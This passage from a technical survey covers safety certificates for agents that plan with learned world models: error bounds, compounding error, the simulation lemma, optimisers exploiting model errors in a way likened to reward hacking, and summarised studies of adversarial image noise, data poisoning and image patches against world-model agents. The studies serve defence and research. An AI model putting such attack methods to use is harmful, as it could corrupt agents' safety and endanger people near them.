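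These proofs compare a network with equations, so they apply to a real tank or spacecraft only if the equations describe it. The researchers also certified a network of 67,000 parameters against a larger network of 4.2 million that had learned a chaotic system from data. This took 89 hours and gave a loose bound of 0.6 on how far the small network's output can differ from the large one's. To bound the small network's error against the system itself, an engineer would have to add the large network's error, which has no proven bound.

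### Average error and worst-case error

Developers usually report a model's average error on held-out data, which is also roughly what training minimises. A low average can hide larger errors from particular starting states, as Mathiesen and colleagues found when they trained a network to predict the next 50 states of a system with two variables. The network's mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045, less than half their tolerance of 0.1. Their verifier certified 99.03% of the region but also found that the error exceeded 0.1 from two starting states near a corner, where training data is often sparse.

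Those violations may have been small, but the average does not rule out large ones. A model with an error of 1 on one input in 500 and zero on the rest would also have a mean squared error of 0.002. For a combined claim, the engineer needs the worst-case error, or at least a bound that new errors rarely exceed.

### Limits on how fast the error can change

When engineers know the world only through data, the simplest regularity assumption is that the model's error can't change too quickly. A Lipschitz constant L is a number such that moving the input by some distance changes the error by at most L times that distance. Knuth, Chou and colleagues, in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use it to bound the error over a region:

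ε = L × b + e

Here b is the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest training point, and e is the largest error at a training point. In one small example, L = 0.192, b = 0.363 and e = 0.116, so ε is about 0.186.

In the braking tests, every speed between 1 and 10 m/s is within 0.5 m/s of a measured speed, and the measured errors are all zero. If the error changes by at most 0.4 m/s² for each m/s of speed, it can't exceed 0.2 m/s² anywhere in that range. This assumption rules out the dip to 1 m/s², which would require the error to change by at least 8 m/s² for each m/s.

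The true L is usually unknown. Knuth and colleagues estimate it by drawing many batches of pairs of samples, recording the steepest slope in each batch, and fitting a distribution with a finite upper limit to these slopes. They then use the top of a confidence interval for that limit as L. Their guarantee needs three such constants, each with 97.5% confidence, which gives about 93% overall. But these percentages are exact only as the number of pairs in each batch goes to infinity. They also test statistically whether the slopes fit the assumed distribution, but a narrow dip that no sample touched would affect neither the recorded slopes nor the test. The method also requires deterministic dynamics, because two different outcomes from the same input would imply an infinite slope.

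Covering a region takes a lot of data when there are many variables. For a simulated drone with six state variables and six controls, the researchers used nine million training points and another million to estimate L, and obtained ε = 0.134. A regular grid of nine million points would have fewer than four values per variable. The researchers therefore claim accuracy only in a trusted region made of small balls around training points.

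### Gaussian processes

If the model is accurate in some places and poor in others, a single ε for the whole region has to cover the poor places and is larger than necessary elsewhere. Gaussian process regression gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at each input x. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows away from it. How fast it grows depends on the kernel, a formula for how closely related the function's values are at two inputs.

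It is tempting to treat μ ± 2σ as an error bound. But that interval has its stated probability only if the true function is a random draw from the distribution that the method assumes at the start. The real dynamics are one fixed function. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prove a bound for a fixed function. With probability at least 1 − δ,

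|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for every x at once, where

β = B + R √( log det(K + λI) − 2 log δ )

R limits the measurement noise, K is the table of kernel values between the measured inputs, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance that the regression assumes, or 1 if that is larger. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness relative to the kernel. (The full name is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm.)

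Without noise, the bound is at most B times a factor that depends only on the kernel and the positions of the samples. Suppose B is 2, the only measurement is a value of zero at x = 0, and the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs. The factor is then √(1 − exp(−x²)), so the function's absolute value is at most 0.94 at x = 0.5 and 1.98 at x = 2. If B were 4, both limits would double.

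The guarantee therefore depends on B, which an engineer can't determine from data. The norm of the smoothest function that passes through the measurements is only a lower limit, because the true function may be rougher. According to the survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), the problem remains largely unsolved. Fiedler and colleagues found that many control researchers set β to a convenient constant, which may work but loses the guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports experiments in which an invalid limit on the norm led to significant safety violations.

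Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm by sampling the function ever more densely and extrapolating from how the computed norm levels off. This needs noise-free measurements and a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. An engineer may find that smoothness easier to judge than a number like B, but it is still an assumption about how the function behaves between samples. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) assumes a Lipschitz constant instead of a norm bound. This is a weaker assumption because, as *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* notes, a bound on the norm already implies a bound on the slope with common kernels.

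The bound also depends on R. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the noise never exceeds a fixed size. The paper's bound holds with certainty if the limits on the noise and the norm are right.

### Intervals for a finite model

If the model has finitely many states, there is nothing between the samples to worry about. Engineers can try each action in each state many times and count the outcomes. If an outcome has a share p̂ of N independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true probability within

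p̂ ± √( log(2/γ) / 2N )

except with probability at most γ. To make all the intervals hold at once, the engineer divides the allowed failure probability among them.

The warehouse robot collides on 0.1% of its aisle crossings and finishes its shift on 20%. If 10,000 recorded crossings show exactly these shares, then for 99% confidence in all three outcomes together, γ is 0.01/3 and the margin is about 0.018. The chance of a collision per crossing could be as high as 0.019. In the worst case the intervals allow, the robot collides before the end of its shift with probability 0.09, although the best estimate is 0.005. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) warns that small errors of this kind accumulate along a path.

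With the same data, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the counts, lowers the limit per crossing to about 0.0023 and the limit per shift to about 0.012. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that using better intervals and the model's structure can reduce the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

Engineers often collect some data, compute the intervals, and collect more if the intervals are too wide. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that this resembles repeating an experiment until the result looks right. Most earlier methods used the whole allowed failure probability in every round, which invalidates their proofs. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the engineer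 checks them. Their method needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method.

The other assumption concerns outcomes that have never been observed. If a coin is flipped forever, the probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all and 0 otherwise, and no finite run of tails is enough to determine which is true. Engineers therefore have to know which transitions are possible, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.001, the probability of missing a possible transition in 10,000 trials is at most about 0.00005. If a transition's probability interval still includes zero, the transition may not exist. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification then resembles a game against an opponent and needs a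 special kind of automaton.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no regularity assumption, but it doesn't bound the worst case. *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems* (2024) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction. The engineer trains the model on part of the data, computes its errors on the n held-out cases, and sorts them. For a chosen failure probability α, the bound q is the error in position

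⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose an engineer holds back 19 braking tests and finds that the 18th smallest error in predicted stopping distance is 0.6 m. With α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is 0.6 m.

If the 19 tests and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore falls within the first 18 with probability 18/20, or 90%. This holds for any model, but a bad model gets a large q.

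With α = 0.01, the position would be 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the bound is infinite. A 1% failure probability requires at least 99 held-out cases, and a guarantee for a whole run requires more. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) divides the failure probability equally among the steps of a plan. For a 5% risk over 50 steps, each step gets 0.1%, which requires at least 999 held-out transitions. A second network estimates how large the error tends to be, and in which directions, for each state and action, and q scales the bound based on these estimates. The paper's world model predicts compressed camera images, so the bound doesn't cover information that the compression discards.

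The 90% is an average over all cases. If a tenth of all braking happens on wet roads, the bound can fail on every wet road and still be correct. When it fails, the error can be any size. The hidden dip between 7 and 8 m/s doesn't make the bound false, because the stops it affects count towards the permitted 10%.

### When the policy changes

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for an agent whose policy changes. Suppose the model's error for Delgrange's delivery robot is always below 0.1 m in the main corridor and 2 m in the shortcut, and the robot spends 2% of its time in the shortcut under the old policy. With plenty of data and α = 0.05, the conformal bound is below 0.1 m and fails 2% of the time. If the robot spends 60% of its time in the shortcut under a new policy, the same bound fails 60% of the time, although neither the model nor the warehouse has changed.

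In general, the failure probability can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions of situations that the two policies encounter. That distance is 0.58 here, which accounts for the whole increase from 0.02 to 0.60. Engineers can't measure it from the old data alone, because it depends on the situations the new policy encounters.

Bounds that hold for each state and action separately avoid this failure by becoming wide for actions the old policy rarely tried. With only ten trials of an action, the Hoeffding margin in the warehouse example is 0.57, which leaves almost every probability possible.

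| Source of the bound | Main assumption | Where the old policy collected no data |
|---|---|---|
| Proof from equations | The equations describe the world | The bound still holds |
| Lipschitz constant | The limit on the slope is right | The bound grows with distance from the data |
| Gaussian process | The limits on the norm and the noise are right | The bound grows to a maximum that depends on the kernel and β |
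| Transition intervals | The possible next states are known | Any probability from 0 to 1 remains possible |
| Split conformal prediction | New cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones | The bound stays the same and may be wrong |

Knuth and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring the limits of an agent's data. When the planner kept the simulated drone in the trusted region, the drone stayed within 0.008 of its planned path in every trial. When the planner used the learned model without this restriction, the drone strayed by 10.6 on average, even with the same kind of feedback control.

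Nath and colleagues assume that the errors during operation are exchangeable with those in the held-out data. To make this more plausible, they collect the held-out data from runs with varied starting points and goals, and keep the planner close to the states in that data. Staying near those states helps, but it doesn't make the data exchangeable, since a new policy may visit them in different proportions or choose different actions there.

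The difficulty is greater when other people or robots react to the agent. If a car gives pedestrians more room because its error bound is large, the pedestrians may walk differently, and then the errors used to compute the bound no longer represent their behaviour. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, since the bound and the policy depend on each other. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, alternate between updating the bound and updating the policy, and give conditions under which this process converges.

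*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this kind of convergence doesn't guarantee a valid bound after each update. Another approach reweights the old data to match the new policy, which requires estimating how much more often each situation will now occur. The paper instead assumes a limit on how much the errors can change for a given change in policy, and widens the bound to match. This is also a regularity assumption, but it concerns how the errors respond to the policy rather than how they vary between states.

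## How model error invalidates a policy's certificate

A policy claim and a model claim together limit the probability of a violation in the world, even without a proof of the combined claim. But the limit weakens with every step, because the world can depart from the model at each one. The limit also assumes that the error bound holds wherever the agent goes, and either optimisation or an attacker can lead the agent to places where it doesn't.

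### Errors that accumulate by chance

Suppose the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state is at most δ for every state and action. The two distributions then share at least 1 − δ of their probability. For example, if the model gives a robot a 1% chance of slipping and the true chance is 3%, the distributions share 1% on slipping and 97% on not slipping, or 98% in total, so the distance is 0.02.

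To compare the model with the world, mathematicians imagine one run in each and draw the random outcomes together, so that the runs agree as often as possible. They call this a coupling. At each step, with probability at least 1 − δ, the draw comes from the shared part and both runs move to the same state. The policy then faces the same state in both runs, so it can choose the same action, and the argument repeats. The runs are therefore identical for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. While they are identical, the run in the world violates the specification only if the run in the model does too. This gives

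P(violation in the world within H steps) ≤ P(violation in the model within H steps) + 1 − (1 − δ)^H

With δ = 0.001, a policy certified to have zero probability of a violation in the model could have a violation probability in the world of up to 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. This upper bound approaches 100% as the number of steps, H, grows. A barrier function that proves safety in the model for all time therefore gives no guarantee of this kind in the world for an agent that runs indefinitely.

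No better bound follows from δ alone. If the model predicts that a robot never slips, but the real robot slips with probability δ at each step, the probability of a slip within H steps is exactly 1 − (1 − δ)^H.

To keep the added risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, the model's error per step, δ, must be at most about 0.00001. Using Hoeffding's inequality, an engineer would need about 26 billion trials of one action in one state to estimate a single probability to within 0.00001 with 99% confidence.

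### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning researchers usually work with a policy's value, the expected total of its rewards after a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. They call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, and no value can exceed it if every reward lies between 0 and 1.

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in the world. If the model's rewards are exact, the difference is at most

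γδ / (1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this formula overestimates how errors accumulate. The usual proof adds a fresh error of δ at every step, as if runs that had already separated could separate again, and the total soon exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two runs still share, as in the coupling argument, and obtain

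1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With γ = 0.999 and δ = 0.01, the original lemma allows a difference of 9,990, although no value can exceed 1,000. The new limit is 909. This limit can't be tightened, because the slipping robot reaches it if the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step before its first slip. For very small errors, the two formulas nearly agree.

One can also read γ as the probability that a task continues for another step. Then model error adds at most γδ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)) to the probability of a violation before the task ends. For a task that lasts 1,000 steps on average, with δ = 0.001, the bound is about 0.5.

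### When these bounds are loose

The formulas use the largest error at any state and action, even one the agent rarely visits. Suppose the model of Delgrange's delivery robot has an error of 0.0001 in the main corridor and 0.05 in the shortcut. Over 100 steps, the bound on the added risk with δ = 0.05 is 99%. But if the policy takes only one of those steps in the shortcut, the two runs stay identical with probability at least 0.9999⁹⁹ × 0.95, so the added risk is at most 5.9%. For a policy that takes 60 steps there, the bound is 95%. An engineer who knows where the errors are can get a much better bound, but has to recalculate it whenever the policy changes.

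The formulas also count every separation of the two runs as a possible violation, although a robot a millimetre from its predicted position is usually just as safe. If the dynamics are deterministic, any difference between the predicted and true next state, however small, makes the total variation distance 1. The distance is therefore 1 for the vehicle whose brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the model's 5, and the coupling bound gives no information about it.

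For such systems, engineers measure the error as a distance. Suppose each one-step prediction is off by at most ε, and one step of the closed loop in the model multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L. The gap e(t) between the run in the model and the run in the world then satisfies

e(t+1) ≤ L × e(t) + ε

Suppose the model's prediction is off by at most 1 cm per step (ε = 1 cm), and the existing gap between the predicted and actual positions can grow by 10% per step (L = 1.1). After 50 steps, the gap could reach 11.6 m. This is called compounding error, and it happens because each prediction starts from the last one. With L = 0.9, the policy's corrections shrink the existing gap by at least 10% per step, so the gap never exceeds 10 cm even as new errors are added. A policy that keeps more than 10 cm from every obstacle in the model is then also safe in the world.

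A low one-step error on recorded data is weak evidence about how well a policy will perform. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lambert and colleagues deliberately altered the last layer of a network that predicts the motion of a pole balanced on a cart. The change made the agent much worse at balancing the pole without worsening the network's fit to the validation data.

### Errors that optimisation seeks out

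The coupling argument works for any policy if δ limits the error everywhere. If engineers have only measured an average error, it matters how they chose the policy. Suppose a planner compares 100 manoeuvres that would each hit an obstacle, overlapping it by 5 cm. The model's errors in predicted clearance are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm. On average, the manoeuvre that looks best appears to clear the obstacle by 20 cm. With 10,000 manoeuvres, this apparent clearance rises to more than 33 cm.

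A more thorough search makes model exploitation worse, even when the model's errors average zero. Similarly, Wang and colleagues point out that a model whose stated confidence is right on average may still be overconfident about the plans the agent selects.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversed ranking. Write J(π) for a policy's value in the world and Ĵ(π) for its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

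J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

An agent that chose between these two policies using the model would pick the worse one.

The paper proves that such a pair exists under three conditions:

- Neither the model nor the world gives every policy the same value. The paper calls such models non-trivial.
- The model and the world don't rank all policies identically, which makes them non-equivalent.
- The available policies include an open subset. This means that for at least one policy that gives every action some probability, all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities are also available.

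Two rankings can differ without putting any pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, the model might give two policies the same value when one of them is better in the world. The theorem shows that if the set of policies contains an open subset, there must also be a pair that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because both sets contain an open subset.

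The proof compares gradients, which measure how the value changes as the policy's action probabilities change. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. In both the world and the model, its value rises by 1 for each unit of the first probability. The second has no effect in the world, but in the model it raises the value by 0.1 per unit. If an optimiser lowers the first by 0.001 and raises the second by 0.011, the value rises by 0.0001 in the model and falls by 0.001 in the world. Such a step exists wherever the two gradients are non-zero and point in different directions, even if the angle between them is small.

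The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and for such functions, agreement throughout a small region extends to the whole policy space. The model and the world would then rank all policies identically, which the theorem's conditions exclude.

### How exploitation differs from reward hacking

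The definition follows one that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, where a policy scores well on the reward its designers wrote down but badly on the one they intended. Their proofs don't carry over to models, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities.

Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, but not vice versa. Suppose a robot has two buttons and earns a reward for pressing the correct one, whatever state it is in. If the designers reward the wrong button, they reverse the ranking of policies. No error in the transition model can reverse that ranking, because the reward doesn't depend on where the robot ends up.

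The two problems also differ when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Under mild conditions, for any intended reward there is another reward that ranks the listed policies differently without reversing the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that similar conditions don't guarantee such an alternative for transition models, and leaves open which conditions would.

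### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore introduces a tolerance τ and counts a reversal only if the two policies' values differ by more than τ in the model and by more than τ in the world. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

H(τ, δ) = [1 + τ + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ)] / 2

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's bound, B. If a reversal exceeds the tolerance, the gap in the model and the gap in the world add up to more than 2τ. Their sum is also at most the model's error about π plus its error about π′, which is at most 2B. Such a reversal is therefore possible only if B is greater than τ, and H(τ, δ) is the effective horizon at which B equals τ.

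With a tolerance of τ = 1 and a model error of δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps, and with τ = 0.1 it falls to 3.7. Planning with an effective horizon of 100 steps and a tolerance of 1 requires a model error of at most about 0.0001. As a rule of thumb, a horizon below √(τ/δ) is safe, so making the horizon ten times longer requires an error a hundred times smaller.

The paper also gives an example in which the formula is exact. Suppose a walking robot has two gaits and earns a reward of 1 for each step until it falls. In the real world, one gait never causes a fall and the other causes one with probability δ per step. The model reverses these probabilities. Beyond the safe horizon, the reversal exceeds the tolerance. An engineer who certifies the gait that never causes a fall in the model gets a violation probability of zero, but with δ = 0.01 the real robot has a 63% chance of falling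 within 100 steps.

A plan within the safe horizon can still lose more than the tolerance. If the effective horizon is 11 steps and δ is 0.01, then B is 1, and the bound allows a policy that looks 0.05 better in the model to be 1.9 worse in the world. This doesn't count as a reversal at a tolerance of 1 because the gap in the model is too small. Lobel and Parr show that an agent using the model's best policy loses at most 2B, here 2, compared with the best policy in the world.

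Shortening the horizon can also make a planner give too little weight to a later crash. If the vehicle approaching the wall chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, the model predicts that it needs 20 steps to stop from 10 m/s. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, a crash 20 steps ahead counts only 15% as much as an immediate one, so a planner may accept it for a faster trip.

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't directly cover a robot with continuous positions. A model may also reverse the ranking of two safe policies because one is slower than the model predicts. Conversely, a model can rank every policy correctly and still invalidate a certificate. If it understates every collision probability by a factor of ten, the safest policy still ranks first, but a policy certified at a 0.1% collision probability has a real one of 1%.

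Developers try to limit how much a policy exploits the model's errors by training it pessimistically where data is scarce, or by checking whether several models disagree. Neither method changes the theorem, but both can keep the agent away from the model's largest errors.

### Errors that an attacker creates

An attacker can create new errors, beyond the existing ones that an optimiser exploits. Researchers have tested this by altering the agent's observations and its training data, and by disrupting how it ranks imagined futures. All results below come from simulations in which the attacker had full access to the agent's networks.

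In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) altered the camera images of four Dreamer-family agents on 20 control tasks. They compared random noise with noise chosen to disrupt the agent, using the same limit on how far each pixel could change. They averaged performance over a range of limits, on a scale where 1 is roughly perfect. R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four, scored 0.87 on robot manipulation tasks with random noise and between 0.47 and 0.65 with five kinds of chosen noise. On tasks such as walking and balancing, it scored 0.82 with random noise and between 0.35 and 0.42 with chosen noise.

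Noise that lowered the agent's estimate of its future reward did the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. Noise aimed directly at the agent's actions did the most damage in only 12. A test that aims noise at only one target can therefore make an agent look more robust than it is.

On four of the tasks, the researchers added noise to only half of each episode. Noise in the first half did more harm than noise in the second. The agent's memory may carry early errors forward, but an early attack can also leave the robot in a worse physical position, and either could explain the scores.

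In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked the training data. Their main target was TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model. They trained its model on a million clean transitions, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 more, of which the attacker could alter up to 10%. On a task in which a simulated dog runs, the agent's total reward fell from 637 to 478.

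The altered data was hard to recognise. On the dog task, the fine-tuning data differed from a clean model's predictions by 5.2% on average, compared with 5.1% before the attack. A detector did little better than guessing on the two tasks where the researchers tested it against the stealthy version of the attack. A standard defence that discards the most surprising transitions made the attack stronger on a humanoid walking task, possibly because it removed clean data. The researchers didn't test detectors designed to catch this attack. The fine-tuned model's error during operation rose from 5.2% to 6.4% on the dog task, so a check at run time might reveal the attack, though only after the agent had begun to use the corrupted model.

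Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *TRAP*, placed a fixed patch in the camera image without changing the model or its training data. They designed the patch to lower the scores of the imagined futures that the agent would otherwise rank highest. TD-MPC2's return fell from 635 to 10 on a task in which a simulated cheetah runs. The table compares the patches and the altered training data with similar random changes.

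| Study | What changed | Agent and task | Return lost, random change | Return lost, chosen change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Training data | TD-MPC2, dog running | 5% | 25% |
| Hu and colleagues | Training data | TD-MPC2, humanoid walking | 5% | 11% |
| Hu and colleagues | Training data | TD-MPC2, robot arm pushing | 17% | 8% |
| Duan and colleagues | Patch in image | TD-MPC2, cheetah running | 9% | 98% |
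| Duan and colleagues | Patch in image | TD-MPC2, two-legged walking | 2% | 92% |
| Duan and colleagues | Patch in image | DreamerV3, humanoid walking | 3% | 70% |
| Duan and colleagues | Patch in image | DreamerV3, dog running | 0% | 10% |
| Duan and colleagues | Patch in image | DreamerV3, Breakout (Atari game) | 97% | 99% |

Chosen changes usually did much more harm than random ones, but on two of the 12 tasks that Hu and colleagues tested, random changes did more harm than their attack, which they had tuned to stay hidden. On the Atari games, almost any patch ruined the agent's play, so those results are not evidence that the ranking of futures is a special weakness.

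The other tasks give better evidence that a reversed ranking causes the failures. When Duan and colleagues removed the part of their method that targets the highest-ranked futures, the attack almost stopped working. But Wang and colleagues caution that the patch can also distort the agent's estimate of its current state, so the reversed ranking may not be the only cause.

These three studies measured return or task success, which can fall without any safety violation. Wang and colleagues describe two attacks that bear more directly on safety. BadDreamer trains a driving model on altered videos until it leaves a visible rider out of its predictions. A system that learned to drive using this model then planned paths that didn't avoid the rider, although the researchers didn't run those plans in a vehicle or an interactive simulation. AdvDO, which alters the recorded movements of other road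 users, caused collisions in simulated driving.

### Why a bound from ordinary data does not cover chosen inputs

A camera image of 64 × 64 pixels in three colours contains 12,288 numbers. Suppose an attacker can raise or lower each number by one unit, and each change moves the model's prediction up or down by the same small amount. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their combined effect is typically about √12,288, or 111, times that amount. An attacker who knows the direction of each effect can make them all add up to 12,288 times that amount. The attacker's change therefore moves the prediction about 111 times as far as a typical random change of the same size.

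Random testing would almost never reveal this weakness, because the probability that random changes produce even a tenth of the attacker's effect is less than 1 in 10²⁶. Real networks aren't this simple, but the calculation suggests why an agent can tolerate random noise yet fail when an attacker chooses noise that is no larger.

A conformal bound has the same weakness, because an attacker can search for the cases in which the bound is allowed to fail, or create inputs that are not exchangeable with the held-out data. A defence's success against one fixed attack is also weak evidence of its robustness, because attackers can adapt. Zhang and colleagues found that compressing, smoothing or adding noise to the images gave limited protection against an attack adapted to these defences.

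A worst-case bound over a region covers any state and action inside it, including deliberately chosen ones. But an attack on observations can cause a crash while both the model claim and the combined claim remain true. Suppose an attacker makes the vehicle's distance sensor read 2.5 m too high. The vehicle then brakes at 11 m instead of 13.5 m and hits the wall at 3.5 m/s. The brakes are still within the error set, but the proof assumed that the policy received the correct distance. To cover this attack, the engineer has to include the sensor error in the proof. The policy would then need to brake at a reading of at least 15.7 m to be safe with the weakest brakes in the set.

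Altered training data can make the claim about the model false. In the warehouse example, with ten collisions in 10,000 recorded crossings, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit was 0.0023 per crossing. If an attacker relabels those ten collisions as safe crossings, the limit falls to about 0.0006, below the true probability of 0.001. The statistical method is still correct, but it describes the altered records. Engineers who know that an attacker changed at most ten records can allow for ten extra collisions, which restores the limit of 0.0023. If the attacker could have changed 10% of the records, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the engineers would have to allow for 1,000 extra collisions, and the limit would rise above 0.1.

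## Certificates that allow for model error

The bounds in the previous section start from a proof about the model and add an error allowance that grows with every step. An engineer can prove a combined claim by building the error into the proof and showing that the policy is safe under all dynamics in the error set. Such a proof can cover any number of steps if the error bound is correct.

### The basic margin

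A barrier function B defines a certified set, the states where B is zero or negative, which contains every starting state and no unsafe state. The engineer has to show that the true closed loop never leaves this set, knowing only that the model's prediction of the next state is off by at most ε.

Suppose B has Lipschitz constant L, so that an error of ε in the state changes B by at most Lε. The engineer checks that, from every state s in the certified set,

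B(f̂(s, π(s))) ≤ −Lε

The true next state lies within ε of the predicted one, so

B(f(s, π(s))) ≤ B(f̂(s, π(s))) + Lε ≤ 0

The true next state is therefore also in the certified set, and the same argument applies to the following step. The argument holds whichever member of the error set is the true one.

The margin Lε stays the same however long the run lasts. Error compounds when a proof compares a run in the model with a run in the world, because the two drift apart. This proof follows only the run in the world and uses the model for one step at a time, from the agent's actual state. The error bound is guaranteed only in the region D, but the proof needs it only in the certified set, which no run leaves, and only for the actions the policy takes.

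For the vehicle approaching the wall at 10 m/s, we can treat the whole stop as one step and define B as the negative of the distance left to the wall when the vehicle stops, so L is 1. The model predicts a stopping distance of 10 m, and the weakest brakes in the error set need 13.2 m, so ε is 3.2 m. The policy that brakes 13.5 m from the wall passes because the model predicts a gap of 3.5 m, which is larger than ε. The policy that brakes at 11 m fails because the predicted gap is only 1 m.

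The margin can be much larger than necessary. For example, let B = v²/7.6 − d, the stopping distance with the weakest brakes minus the distance to the wall. Under full braking, B changes at a rate of v − (b/3.8)v, so it never rises if b is at least 3.8. For the policy that brakes at 13.5 m, B starts at −0.34 and therefore stays negative, which proves that the policy is safe with every brake in the set.

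Suppose the engineer checks the same B with the general margin, in steps of 0.1 seconds. At 10 m/s, the error in the predicted speed can change B by about 0.3 m, so Lε is at least that large. At 0.5 m/s, the model lowers B by less than 1 cm per step, so the check fails even though the vehicle is safe. This happens because L reflects the steepest part of B, but the margin applies everywhere. Engineers can make the check less conservative by using a separate L for each part of the state space, or by checking the error set directly, as in the calculation with b.

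No refinement helps if the error set is too large. If the model's value for b may be off by e, the vehicle could need 50/(5 − e) metres to stop. If its sensors first detect the wall at 20 m and e exceeds 2.5 m/s², even a policy that brakes fully as soon as it detects the wall might hit it. No policy can then be certified at this speed, even if the real brakes are adequate. The engineer needs better measurements, a longer-range sensor or a lower approach speed.

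### Worst-case probabilities

For a model with finitely many states, the error set usually consists of an interval for each transition probability. The equation for the probability of eventually failing from state s becomes

p(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × p(s′)

where the maximum is over all probabilities that lie in their intervals and add up to 1. To find it, the computer first gives every next state its lowest allowed probability. It then assigns what is left to the most dangerous next state until that reaches its upper limit, moves on to the second most dangerous, and so on. It repeats this for every state until the values of p settle.

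The warehouse robot collides on 0.1% of its aisle crossings and finishes its shift on 20% of them. If each probability may be off by ε, then in the worst case the first is 0.001 + ε and the second is 0.2 − ε, so the robot collides before the end of its shift with probability (0.001 + ε)/0.201.

Suppose the robot can also drive cautiously, which cuts the collision probability per crossing to 0.0002 but halves the chance of finishing on any crossing to 0.1. Its worst-case risk per shift is then (0.0002 + ε)/0.1002.

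| Error ε in each probability | Worst-case risk per shift, normal driving | Worst-case risk per shift, cautious driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.005 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.01 | 5.5% | 10.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |

If the specification allows a 5% risk per shift, an engineer can certify cautious driving up to a model error of about 0.005 and normal driving up to about 0.009. Cautious driving is safer if the model is exact, but a large enough error makes it look riskier than normal driving, because it takes twice as many crossings to finish a shift and, in the worst case, the error adds risk at each one. The policy with the lower worst-case risk may therefore be the more dangerous one in the real warehouse.

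The calculation uses the worst probabilities for each state separately. In a larger model, it can combine errors that would not all occur in any one world. The bound is then still valid, but looser.

### A certified region that grows with the data

An agent that learns by acting needs data to shrink its error bound, but it may not be able to collect that data safely until the bound is small. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) showed how to start with a small certified region and expand it for a fixed controller. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this while also improving the policy.

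The method begins with a rough model from physics and a policy that is safe in some small region. A Gaussian process learns the difference between the rough model and the true dynamics, and gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ at each state and action. The researchers assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state is within βσ of μ for all states and actions at once, and after every round of data collection.

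The certificate is a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step from a state with v ≤ c lowers v, an agent that starts in one of these states stays among them and eventually approaches the goal. These states form a region of attraction, and v − c is a barrier function for it.

The agent then repeats five steps:

1. It adjusts the policy to lower its expected cost, with a penalty where the worst-case next value of v is too high.
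2. It computes an upper limit on v after one step, v(μ) + Lβσ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of v. This is the basic margin again, with an ε that varies from place to place.
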